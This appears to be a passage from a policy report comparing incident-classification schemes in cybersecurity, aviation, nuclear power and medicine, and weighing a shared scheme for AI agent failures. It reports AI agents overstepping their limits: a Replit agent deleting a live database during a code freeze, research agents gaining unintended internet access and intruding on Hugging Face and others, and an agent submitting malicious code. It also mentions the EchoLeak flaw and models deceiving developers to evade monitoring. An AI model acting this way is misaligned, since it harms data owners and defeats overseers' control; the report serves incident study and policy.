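Verizon, a telecommunications company, published the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) in 2010. VERIS describes an incident by who caused it, what they did, which assets they affected, and whether it harmed confidentiality, integrity or availability. Verizon needed a consistent vocabulary for its annual report on data breaches, which combines cases from many organisations. Contributors either use VERIS themselves or let Verizon convert their records to it.

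VERIS suits agent failures better than most security schemes do because its action categories include errors as well as attacks. The Replit case would count as an error that affected the availability of a database. The actor is harder to classify because VERIS divides actors into outsiders, insiders and business partners. A reviewer could call the agent an insider, but the record would then look like an employee's mistake.

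CISA uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System to decide which incidents need its attention first. An assessor rates factors such as the effect on the victim's work, the information lost, the difficulty of recovery, the apparent attacker and the possible effects on other sectors. A weighted average of these ratings gives a score from 0 to 100, which determines the incident's priority level. The levels correspond to a severity scale that the US government adopted in 2016 so that its agencies would describe cyber incidents in the same way.

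The score is a guide to priorities rather than a measure of damage. Two equally damaging incidents can have different scores if the attacker in one seems to be a foreign government. This makes sense for an agency with limited staff, but a company can't use the score to show that its incidents were less harmful than a competitor's.

MITRE began ATT&CK, a vocabulary for what attackers do, in 2013 and published it in 2015. Like MITRE's ATLAS, it sorts these actions by tactic and technique. Sending a deceptive email, for example, is a technique for gaining access to a network. ATT&CK gave defenders a list of known techniques to check their protections against. In 2021, CISA helped publish advice for analysts on using it, and Business Wire's *CISA Issues Guidance for Using MITRE ATT&CK® for Cyber Threat Intelligence* described ATT&CK as widely used by network defenders.

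CISA built ATT&CK into its updated incident reporting form on November 9, 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), the form records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and uses ATT&CK terms for the activity the victim observed. If two companies describe the same technique in their own words, an analyst may not realise they faced the same attacker. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* explains that consistent terms make it easier for CISA to find the connection and warn other likely targets.

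A similar form could have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents affected Hugging Face, a customer of Modal and a customer of Organization 1. Each victim could see only part of the activity. If they had all quickly reported what they saw to one agency in the same terms, an analyst might have linked the reports, even without knowing the agents' instructions, before OpenAI identified its agents as the source.

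CISA estimates that the form takes about 30 minutes to complete. Infosecurity Magazine reported that only federal civilian agencies must currently report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect the information they submit from disclosure.

None of the form's four incident types clearly fits an agent that deletes a database by itself. Federal guidance also emphasizes attacks. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a legal definition of an incident that doesn't require an attacker, but all seven of its examples include one. A company that relied on the examples might not record an accidental deletion.

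### Incomplete catalogue entries

People now report software flaws faster than NIST can describe them. NIST (2026) announced in April that CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. It added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but a backlog that began in early 2024 was still growing.

Since April 15, 2026, NIST has prioritized certain flaws, including those that attackers are known to have exploited. Other entries stay in the database, but NIST may not analyze them. NIST also moved most of the backlog into a category with no scheduled work.

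NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. This saves work, but the authority may be the maker of the flawed product and so have a reason to prefer a low score. Independent scores can also be inconsistent, as Wunder and colleagues found with CVSS.

CISA published a plan to improve CVE records on September 22, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the CVE programme had already published more than 67,000 records that year and was forecast to reach 96,000 by the end of December. The plan proposes metrics such as the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often records need correction, but sets no targets or deadlines for them. Sceptical experts pointed out that CISA had not released baseline figures or dealt with software identifiers, which specify the products that a flaw affects (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines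 improvement plan for CVE program*).

Eylam Milner, whose company assigns CVE numbers, says in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that some flaws get a number almost immediately and others wait weeks or months, depending on who assigns it.

Assigning a number takes much less work than writing an accurate description, so a catalogue can keep growing while its entries become less useful. This would be a particular problem for a catalogue of agent incidents, because readers learn very little from an incident record that omits the agent's permissions or the order of events. With a CVE entry that has few details, people can at least use the number to identify the flaw they are discussing.

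### Dependence on one funder

In April 2025, MITRE's contract with the US government to run the CVE programme was within hours of expiring, with no renewal in place, when CISA extended it for 11 months. The contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025). It also supported CWE, so a lapse would have affected both the naming of individual flaws and the list of flaw types.

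Some members of the CVE Board responded by announcing a separate CVE Foundation. They said board members had long worried about the "sustainability and neutrality" of a global resource with a single government sponsor. Hartman denied that funding had been the problem and blamed contract administration. Even if he was right, a contract problem at one agency could endanger a system that companies around the world depend on.

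The immediate danger of a funding lapse has passed. An article on longform.social (2026) reported that officials told the board in January 2026 to expect "no funding cliff in March", when the extension was due to end. US legislators have since considered making CISA's role permanent through a proposed addition to the 2027 defence bill, described in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt.

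A law might make the programme more stable without making it less dependent on the United States. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, calls for more international cooperation for this reason. A catalogue of agent failures might need several funders even more, because its contents could embarrass both governments and AI companies.

### Incident reporting rules that still differ

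California's law on reporting data breaches took effect in 2003, and US organisations have since become subject to many other reporting rules, with different definitions and deadlines. The Department of Homeland Security later recommended a clear definition of a reportable incident, a standard timeline and a model form, according to SecurityWeek.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require many companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

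These duties weren't yet in force in November 2026. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and its own target of September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

Much of the dispute is about overlap with other rules. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements. Companies may be exempt if they report to another agency that has an agreement to share information with CISA. But the final text isn't public, so it is unclear how much duplication will remain.

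Even the basic definitions of an incident differ. The one that Nelson and colleagues use includes events that "imminently" endanger data or a system, while the CIRCIA definition in National Law Review includes only substantial events that actually endanger them. A federal agency that stopped an intruder just in time might therefore have to record an incident that a power company would not have to report under CIRCIA.

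CISA didn't mention CIRCIA when it announced its new form, so companies don't know whether they will use that form for mandatory reports. A separate form could make mandatory reports harder to compare with voluntary ones.

### What carried these schemes, and what agents lack

Much of the use of FIPS is due to law and government purchasing. Agencies must rate their systems under FIPS 199. When they encrypt sensitive information, they must also use modules validated under FIPS 140, so companies that want to sell to them have a reason to pay for the testing. Knox Systems, which sells services in this market, says the FIPS 199 category also determines the tier a cloud product must reach under FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services.

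CVE and ATT&CK spread among private companies even though the companies had no general legal duty to use them. Government money paid for much of the work, and the results were free and immediately useful.

| Condition | Where it helped | Position for agent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | FIPS 199 | Some laws require reports of serious harm, but they use different definitions |
| Government purchasing | FIPS 140, and FIPS 199 for cloud services | No established requirement to use common failure categories |
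| Neutral registrar | CVE, although it depends on one government | Several databases assign numbers, but none has a comparable role |
| Immediate use for the data | CVE, CVSS and ATT&CK | Useful for designing tests and warning other platforms, but reports often lack the necessary facts |

These comparisons can't prove which conditions are necessary, because all the schemes compared here survived and others may have failed with the same support. CIRCIA does show that a legal duty isn't enough to produce a working system quickly, since its reporting rules still weren't in force more than four years after the law passed.

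The lack of a neutral registrar matters because companies may be reluctant to give a competitor details of their failures. The Agent Incident Registry already gives each record a permanent number, but its creators work for a company that sells agent-security products. An independent organisation could take over that work, and it wouldn't necessarily have to be a government agency, since FIRST, which maintains CVSS, isn't one.

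The most important difference is that a CVE number refers to a flaw in every copy of the affected software, so other users can look for it, fix it and confirm that the fix worked. A CVE number suits EchoLeak, and there is no obvious reason to invent a separate naming system for similar flaws in agents.

The Replit deletion happened on one platform, and other companies can't install a patch for it. The same agent might not repeat the mistake given the same instructions. But other companies can learn from the conditions that made the deletion possible, such as access to a live database during a code freeze. A shared vocabulary for those conditions and the agent's actions would let them check their own permissions and logs for the same combination.

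## Shared categories in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have each agreed on common categories for failures. Aviation uses them mainly to decide what to investigate, nuclear power to tell the public how serious an event was, and medicine to find patterns in errors across many hospitals.

### Aviation: accidents and serious incidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member countries, sets its definitions in Annex 13 to the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. It adopted the annex in 1951. Countries whose own rules differ must tell ICAO, so other countries can at least see where the definitions diverge. The main terms are roughly:

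- Accident: between boarding and leaving the aircraft, somebody dies or suffers a serious injury, the aircraft sustains major structural damage, or it goes missing.
- Serious incident: the circumstances show that an accident was highly probable.
- Incident: any other occurrence that affects or could affect safety.

According to a note in the annex, an accident and a serious incident differ only in their result. Countries must investigate accidents and, for all but the lightest aircraft, serious incidents. They must therefore investigate a near-collision between two airliners even if no passengers noticed it.

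The labels "accident" and "serious incident" don't reliably show how dangerous an event was. A passenger's broken ankle in turbulence counts as an accident, while a near collision between two full airliners is only a serious incident. To classify an event as a serious incident, investigators have to judge whether an accident was highly probable. ICAO lists examples to guide them, such as a fire in the cabin or a take-off from an occupied runway.

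A separate scheme classifies occurrences by what happened. ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US group of government and industry experts, formed a joint team to write the shared categories. There are now more than 30, including bird strikes, runway excursions (the aircraft leaves the runway) and controlled flight into terrain (the crew flies into the ground without having lost control).

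These categories mix causes, events and consequences, much as OWASP's list for agents does. Icing can cause a crash, for example, and a fire can follow one. The team therefore lets investigators give one accident several categories. For charts of fatal accidents, CAST then chooses a principal category for each accident so that the totals add up. This keeps the detail in the record and still gives usable statistics, although reviewers may disagree about which category is principal.

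### Aviation: confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a programme for reporting such events in 1975. Pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA had NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run the programme. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, with certain exceptions such as accidents and crimes.

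This programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting run by a body that isn't a regulator. They attribute its success to its separation from the regulator, the legal protection, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

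NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report. The database may therefore overrepresent mistakes that air traffic controllers would notice, such as flying at the wrong altitude, and underrepresent those that only the crew knows about. If the number of reports doubles, pilots may be making more mistakes or may just be more willing to report them.

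Aviation can estimate rates for some events by combining sources. In the longer 2025 version of their study, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Bird strikes are unusually easy to count because they often leave a mark on the aircraft and people rarely disagree about whether one happened.

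### Nuclear power: seven levels and three criteria

Several nuclear accidents attracted international attention in the 1980s, and there was no common way to tell the public how serious they were. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened a group of experts in 1989, according to *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a page from Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA. The experts drew on scales already used in France and Japan and had a new one ready in 1990. It initially covered only nuclear power plants. Later editions added other nuclear facilities, transport, and radiation sources in hospitals and industry.

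The scale has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The examples here come from the IAEA leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986: widespread effects on health and the environment |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Russia, 1957: a waste tank exploded |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, US, 1979: severe damage to the reactor core |
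| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999: workers received fatal doses |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: a fire disabled safety systems |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: a shared fault affected the emergency power supply |
| 1 | Anomaly | A facility breached its operating limits |

Assessors rate an event on three criteria and use the highest result:

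- People and the environment: how much radioactive material escaped, or what doses people received.
- Radiological barriers and controls: how badly containment failed inside a major facility, even if nothing got out.
- Defence in depth: how many of the measures that prevent accidents failed, even if nobody was harmed.

The third criterion is the most relevant to agents. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009) explains that most events are failures of equipment or procedures with no actual consequences. A scale based only on harm would rate all of these at zero and could not distinguish a trivial fault from a near disaster.

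### How an event without harm gets a rating

For events at facilities other than operating power reactors, an assessor begins with the worst accident that could have happened if every safety measure had failed. The assessor then counts the independent safety layers that remained and looks up the rating:

| Safety layers remaining | Worst case at Levels 5–7 | Worst case at Levels 3–4 | Worst case at Levels 1–2 |
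|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In one of the IAEA's worked examples, a reactor has recently shut down but still needs cooling when a rise in pressure closes the valves on the cooling system. The worst accident that could result would be rated at Levels 5 to 7. Two other ways to cool the reactor appear to be available, but both require staff to reopen the valves, which is a complicated procedure with limited time to complete it. The assessor therefore counts only one safety layer and rates the event a Level 3 serious incident, although no radiation escaped and nobody was hurt.

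In another example, machinery moves highly radioactive waste into a cell while its shield doors are open. Several interlocks have failed, and the only remaining safety layer is a rule that anyone who enters must carry a dosimeter that sounds an alarm. Staff notice and close the doors. The worst outcome would have been a fatal dose to a worker, which is Level 4, so the event is rated Level 2.

The rating also depends on the quality of the layers. It can be zero if the last layer is extremely reliable, as with a pool so large that its water would take days to heat up. An assessor can also raise the rating by one level for poor procedures, a weak safety culture, or a fault that disabled several measures at once. An event rated on defence in depth alone cannot go above Level 3.

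Counting safety layers might also work for agents. In AISI's tests, the last protection against one agent's malicious code was the maintainer who refused to approve it. On a scale based on harm, this would get the same rating as an attempt that several filters had blocked, but counting safety layers would show how much closer it came to succeeding.

Two parts of the method don't transfer easily to AI agents. The IAEA expects a safety layer to fail in only about one case in 100, but nobody knows how often maintainers would refuse such code. The worst case is also harder to establish for an agent than for a reactor, which contains a known amount of radioactive material. The damage an agent could do depends on its permissions and on what else it can reach. The agents in OpenAI's test had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a worst-case estimate based on their permissions would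 have been far too low.

### The Fukushima rating

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of Level 4 on March 12 and raised it to Level 5 on March 18. France's regulator had already publicly called the accident a Level 6. On April 12, Japan raised the rating to Level 7, the same as Chernobyl.

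The rating rose in April, although most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, because officials had better estimates of the release and had begun rating the three damaged reactors as one event with one combined release instead of separately. Severity can therefore depend on whether an assessor counts related incidents as one event or several, as it would if someone rated the Hugging Face, Modal and Organization 1 intrusions separately.

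The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) includes lessons from the Fukushima accident. In the first days, assessors knew that cooling had failed, which meant at least Level 3 for defence in depth. They didn't know whether the reactor cores had melted or how much radioactive material had escaped, so the rating could have been anything from Level 3 to Level 7. The IAEA now suggests saying that an event is "at least Level 3" instead of choosing a number that may soon change, because frequent changes make people think nobody understands the situation. It also says assessors should add up the releases from all facilities on a site when a single event causes them.

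Developers and victims of agent incidents face similar uncertainty. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data, so giving a minimum severity would have been more honest than giving a single level.

### Who rates a nuclear event

Each country rates its own nuclear events. It usually has the best information, but it may also want to protect its nuclear industry or its regulator's reputation. Critics made this point after Fukushima, and the disagreement between the French and Japanese regulators made their criticism hard to dismiss. The IAEA does not overrule national ratings, and taking part in the scale is voluntary. According to the IAEA, almost 80 countries have appointed officers to handle the ratings.

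The IAEA acknowledges similar pressures within countries. Operators may want a lower rating than the facts justify, and regulators a higher one. Some operators use the ratings as performance indicators, which increases the pressure and can lead to long arguments over whether a minor event is Level 0 or Level 1. The IAEA says nobody should use the scale to compare the safety of facilities, companies or countries, because countries publish minor events differently and serious ones are too rare for meaningful statistics.

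Other critics object to what the scale measures. A statistical study by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) found that many events had no rating and that the ratings didn't match the damage. David Smythe, a British researcher, argued in 2011 that the scale confuses the size of a release with its effects. He proposed a formula based only on the amount released into the air outside the site:

Magnitude = log₁₀(20 × R)

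R is the release in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, converted to an equivalent amount of iodine-131. Fukushima released about a tenth as much as Chernobyl, so its magnitude is one point lower, whereas the official scale puts both at Level 7. This makes Smythe's formula better for comparing disasters, but he gives a zero to every event without an outside release, so the official scale is better for identifying near misses. The failed cooling system in the IAEA's example would get a zero from Smythe, although it was one procedure away from a possible major accident.

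### Medicine: medication errors

NCC MERP, a US council of professional and patient-safety organisations, published an index of medication errors in 1996. The index sorts errors by whether they reached the patient and how much harm they caused. The agent examples below are illustrations.

| Category | Medication error | Similar event with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could lead to an error | An agent has unnecessary permission to delete live data |
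| B | An error doesn't reach the patient | An approval step stops a deletion |
| C | An error reaches the patient but does no harm | An agent sends a harmless message to the wrong person |
| D | The patient needs monitoring, or treatment to prevent harm | Staff must intervene before an agent's action harms an outsider |
| E and F | Temporary harm, with a hospital stay in F | The owner recovers deleted data |
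| G | Permanent harm | Nobody can recover the data |
| H | The patient needs treatment to stay alive | No close equivalent |
| I | The error may have contributed to a death | An agent's action may have contributed to a death |

All four test cases fit usefully into the index. EchoLeak, treated as a weakness, would be category A, and Replit would be E. AISI's tests would be D, since staff had to stop the runs and remove what the agents had left behind. The Hugging Face attack would be at least E, and arguably G, because once someone has copied private data into a public dataset, the data's owner can't be sure of getting it back.

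A later category doesn't always mean greater harm. A patient who recovers fully after emergency treatment is in category H, while one who permanently loses the use of a hand is in G. The council also says that comparing hospitals by their medication error rates has no value, because hospitals have different patients, definitions and ways of finding errors.

### Medicine: shared reporting formats

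In 2005 Congress created a system in which hospitals can voluntarily report errors to Patient Safety Organizations, which analyse them. The law generally keeps these reports out of court. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality then wrote the Common Formats, which specify the facts to collect about events such as falls and surgical or medication errors. The formats separate incidents that reached a patient, near misses that didn't, and unsafe conditions.

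The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that only 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a Patient Safety Organization. Most of those hospitals found it useful, but many of these organisations weren't sending data to the national database. The inspector general recommended that the database also accept other formats, which suggests that the common formats had become an obstacle for some intended users.

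Hospitals also fail to record most harm, and a shared format can't help with events that nobody writes down. In 2012 the inspector general compared hospitals' incident reports with a review of Medicare patients' records and estimated that staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed patients. Often staff hadn't realised that they should report an event.

In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to establish common international terms by publishing a framework for an International Classification for Patient Safety. Its ten main classes cover the type of incident, its outcome, contributing factors, detection and the actions taken afterwards. The WHO called it a conceptual framework because it was not yet a complete classification. It later published a much shorter model covering basic facts about an incident, such as its time, place, type and outcome. Agreeing on a few facts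 seems to have been more realistic than agreeing on a complete set of categories.

Even "near miss" has slightly different meanings in these industries. In medicine, it usually means that an error didn't reach the patient. In aviation, it includes aircraft almost colliding, even though the passengers were in danger. If an agent sends malicious code to a maintainer who rejects it, the event would be a near miss in the aviation sense but a no-harm incident in the medical sense.

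### What Wei and Heim conclude for general-purpose AI

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They studied how these systems work as institutions but did not cover the details of reporting forms. They excluded attacks on AI systems, so their conclusions apply to the Replit case but not directly to EchoLeak.

The main conclusion is that learning from failures and holding companies responsible usually require separate systems. A company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it, but if the agency promises never to punish anyone, it can't hold companies to account. Most industries therefore combine mandatory reporting to a regulator for serious harm with voluntary reporting for lesser events, often to a different organization.

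Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints about identity theft by 10.1% on average. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report a breach even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Closing that loophole reduced complaints about data breaches by 13.1%. Vague terms can also create loopholes. US car manufacturers avoided handing over documents about safety defects by denying that the problems were defects or were related to safety. An AI developer could similarly deny that an agent's action was "significant".

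Wei and Heim recommend a short initial report for severe incidents, with details to follow, and additional voluntary channels for users, employees and outsiders. The channels matter because no single party is likely to know everything. In US agriculture, information about harm from pesticides comes from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies. Adding channels increases the need for a common format. Wei and Heim cite US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, as a warning.

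Wei and Heim are less confident about copying the ASRS. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some of those withdrew. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, because these companies compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

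The study doesn't weigh the costs and benefits of incident reporting, and Wei and Heim acknowledge that other policies might work better. It is also hard to tell from nine industries which features made a system succeed. The railroad case is particularly useful because studies of successful systems can easily mistake a common feature for a necessary one.

### Whether precursors should be reportable

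Wei and Heim support reporting near misses, partly because they far outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Staff probably report serious events more reliably than harmless ones, so the true share of harmless incidents may be even higher.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, goes further and argues that AI companies should have to report precursors, which are events that make a disaster more likely even if it didn't come close to happening. US nuclear plants already report precursors. In 2024, a plant operator notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a secondary containment facility had been out of operation for eight hours. The facility limits the release of radioactive material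 if the core melts. There was no sign of a meltdown, but the operator had to report the event because one of the plant's protections was missing.

The reasoning is that a serious accident usually requires several protections to fail together. If a regulator hears only about accidents, it learns about the weaknesses only after they have all failed. Reports of single failures let it find each weakness while there is still time to fix it.

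The NRC can specify which failures count because it knows which systems a plant has. Ortega proposes something similar for AI. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, with evidence for each claim. It would then have to report within 24 hours any event that weakens one of those claims. If the company had claimed that its model couldn't help a novice attack the electricity grid, evidence that someone had used it that way would be reportable even if the attack failed.

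Ortega considers this clearer than the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff who discover a problem at night may not know what is plausible, particularly if they aren't experts in water systems or power grids. His proposal moves much of this judgement to an earlier, calmer time, but someone still has to decide how much evidence "weakens" a claim, and Ortega leaves that standard for later research. Companies would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible. To counter this, he suggests that a government agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

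OpenAI traces the first unintended internet access by the agents in the Hugging Face attack to training runs in May, two months before the attack. Ortega's proposal covers models after public release, so a regulator would have to extend it to internal tests for it to apply to those runs. With that extension, if OpenAI had claimed that its test environments kept agents off the internet, it would have had to report the access immediately because it contradicted the claim. But a duty to report precursors helps only if the company notices them, and OpenAI reconstructed this history afterwards.

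Requiring a report each time an agent hits a blocked permission would also make the important reports hard to find. A nuclear plant has a limited number of safety systems, while a large platform's agents may be blocked thousands of times a day. It would make more sense to report when a protection fails than every time it works.

### Whether the analogy holds

Ortega's case for using nuclear power and aviation as models rests mostly on how bad the worst outcomes could be, with thousands of deaths in a short time. This is a good reason to want strong reporting rules for AI. It doesn't show that the same rules would work, because that depends on how the industry operates. Five conditions seem to have helped the older schemes:

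| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicine | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few licensed operators | Mostly, for airlines | Yes | No | No, although few companies develop the most advanced models |
| Similar equipment | Yes, within an aircraft type | Partly | No | Partly: shared models, but different tools and permissions |
| Independent investigator | Yes, in many countries | In the US, the regulator investigates | Only in some countries | No |
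| Known exposure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Platforms know it but rarely publish it |
| Legal protection for reporters | Yes, for many mistakes | Varies | Yes, in the US system | Very limited |

A regulator can require every airline or nuclear plant to use the same form because there are few of them, it knows who they all are, and it can withdraw their licences. But anyone with an account can set up an AI agent. The developers of advanced models are the closest equivalent to these licensed operators because there are few of them, but they often can't see what a customer's agent did. Having a small number of companies isn't enough on its own either, as the 800 US railroads show.

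When a part fails on one airliner, other airlines that fly the same type can inspect that part on their own aircraft. Many AI agents also share a model, so a tendency to ignore instructions could appear on several platforms at once. But these agents may have different tools, permissions and system prompts, and a developer can change any of these in minutes without a regulator's approval. A failure report about one agent is therefore a reason to check others that use the same model, but it's weaker evidence about them than a failed part is about other aircraft of the same type.

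**An independent investigator.** The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't regulate or fine anyone. Wei and Heim say that this, and the chance to learn the findings, encourage companies to cooperate. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, but no body has a role comparable to the NTSB's for AI agents. A government could create one.

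**Known exposure.** Aviation authorities know roughly how many flights take place, so they can calculate accidents per million flights. Platforms could count agents' runs just as easily, but the numbers would be harder to interpret because a run can range from a few seconds summarising an email to days of work on a live database. Hours of use or actions with write access might be better units. The condition could hold for agents if companies published the data and agreed on what to count.

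**Legal protection** can make a large difference to voluntary reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. Some US laws protect AI employees who expose serious dangers, but an engineer who reports an ordinary mistake by an agent has no protection comparable to a pilot's.

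The protection would also have to work differently than it does for pilots. A pilot can describe a mistake from memory and usually wants to keep their licence. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so the useful reports must come from the engineers and customers who hold the logs. Their employers may have more to lose from a report than they do. Protecting the company would encourage it to share information, but a customer whose data the agent deleted could then have less evidence for a claim. The law could reduce this conflict by protecting only the report and leaving the original logs available to a court. US patient safety law does something similar with medical records.

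### The reply from medicine

Medicine provides the best evidence that agents can share a common format despite their variety. Hospitals use different equipment, treat different patients and employ people in dozens of professions, yet the medication index and the Common Formats apply to all of them because both schemes describe what happened to the patient. A nurse can record that a patient received the wrong dose and recovered without knowing the model of the infusion pump.

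Agent reports could do the same by recording whether an action affected anyone outside the task, what it did to them and whether anyone could reverse it. These facts don't depend on the model or the platform. They leave out how the failure happened, which a developer needs to know to prevent a repeat, but a separate, more detailed part of the report can cover that.

The reply is weaker on how many events people would report. Medicine had common formats, legal protection and a federal agency to maintain them, and hospital staff still missed most of the harm. Agent failures may be easier to detect in one respect, because a platform can record agents' actions automatically and search the records later, while a hospital has no comparable log of what its staff did. But a nurse usually sees the patient, whereas the person whose data an agent leaked may be unknown to everyone who can read the log.

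## Why agents have no common scheme, and what could be agreed

There are at least six explanations for why AI agents have no scheme comparable to those in aviation or medicine. Several can be true at once, but they call for different remedies, so it matters which ones the evidence supports.

### Six explanations

The field already has too many schemes. The AI Incident Database has had a taxonomy since 2021, and researchers and companies have written many more since then. The simplest explanation for the lack of a common scheme is that the field is young. As Sidhu and colleagues note, the OECD still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term" in 2024, and OWASP published its first list for agents only in December 2025. Airlines had carried passengers for decades before ICAO adopted its definitions. But youth alone does not seem to explain the surplus, since one would expect a young field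 to have too few schemes.

There is better evidence that safety and security specialists start from different assumptions. Security specialists usually assume that an attacker has harmed a system, while safety specialists assume that a system has harmed people. At NIST's May workshop, Raunak and Cihon presented two working categories that follow this division. They proposed separate work on each, with the work on harm caused by AI concentrating on national security and public safety. The Replit deletion was neither an attack nor a threat to national security, so it could easily have been a low priority for both groups. NIST's later plans, as MeriTalk describes them, no longer mention a focus on national security and public safety.

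This division explains why the categories differ, but not why reports lack basic facts. Both kinds of specialist would want to know what an agent deleted and who gave it access.

A third explanation is that platforms log different things and different parties hold the logs. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, reports that workshop participants said model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors might hold the technical records. Buying an agent through a reseller may itself limit what the customer can find out. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar describes a similar split, in which the vendor has the record of the agent's steps and the customer has the logs of the accounts and services the agent used. Investigators can't always replace a missing log by running the agent again, because it may behave differently the second time.

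Information missing from public reports may still have been logged. The tools available to the agents are unknown throughout the Agent Incident Registry, but many of the companies involved probably know what those tools were. A logging standard would help only where no record exists.

Developers may also fear the consequences of reporting, and the evidence is best for fear of liability. In National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lawyers advise companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep documents from the other side in a lawsuit. They also note that the October guidance from the US agencies doesn't mention privilege. Their advice shows that liability affects how companies investigate, but it doesn't show how many reports liability has prevented.

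The evidence is weaker for the other two fears. Trade secrets are a plausible reason for some omissions, such as the name of the research model in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI hasn't given that reason. The danger of copycat attacks depends on the event. A full description of EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it could have helped attackers, but it is hard to see how anyone could exploit the news that Replit's agent had deleted a database. Several developers have also disclosed unauthorised actions by their own agents, so fear doesn't always prevent disclosure. A company could use shared categories in its private records, so fear explains missing reports better than it explains the lack of a shared vocabulary.

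Different legal triggers are a real obstacle to comparing serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

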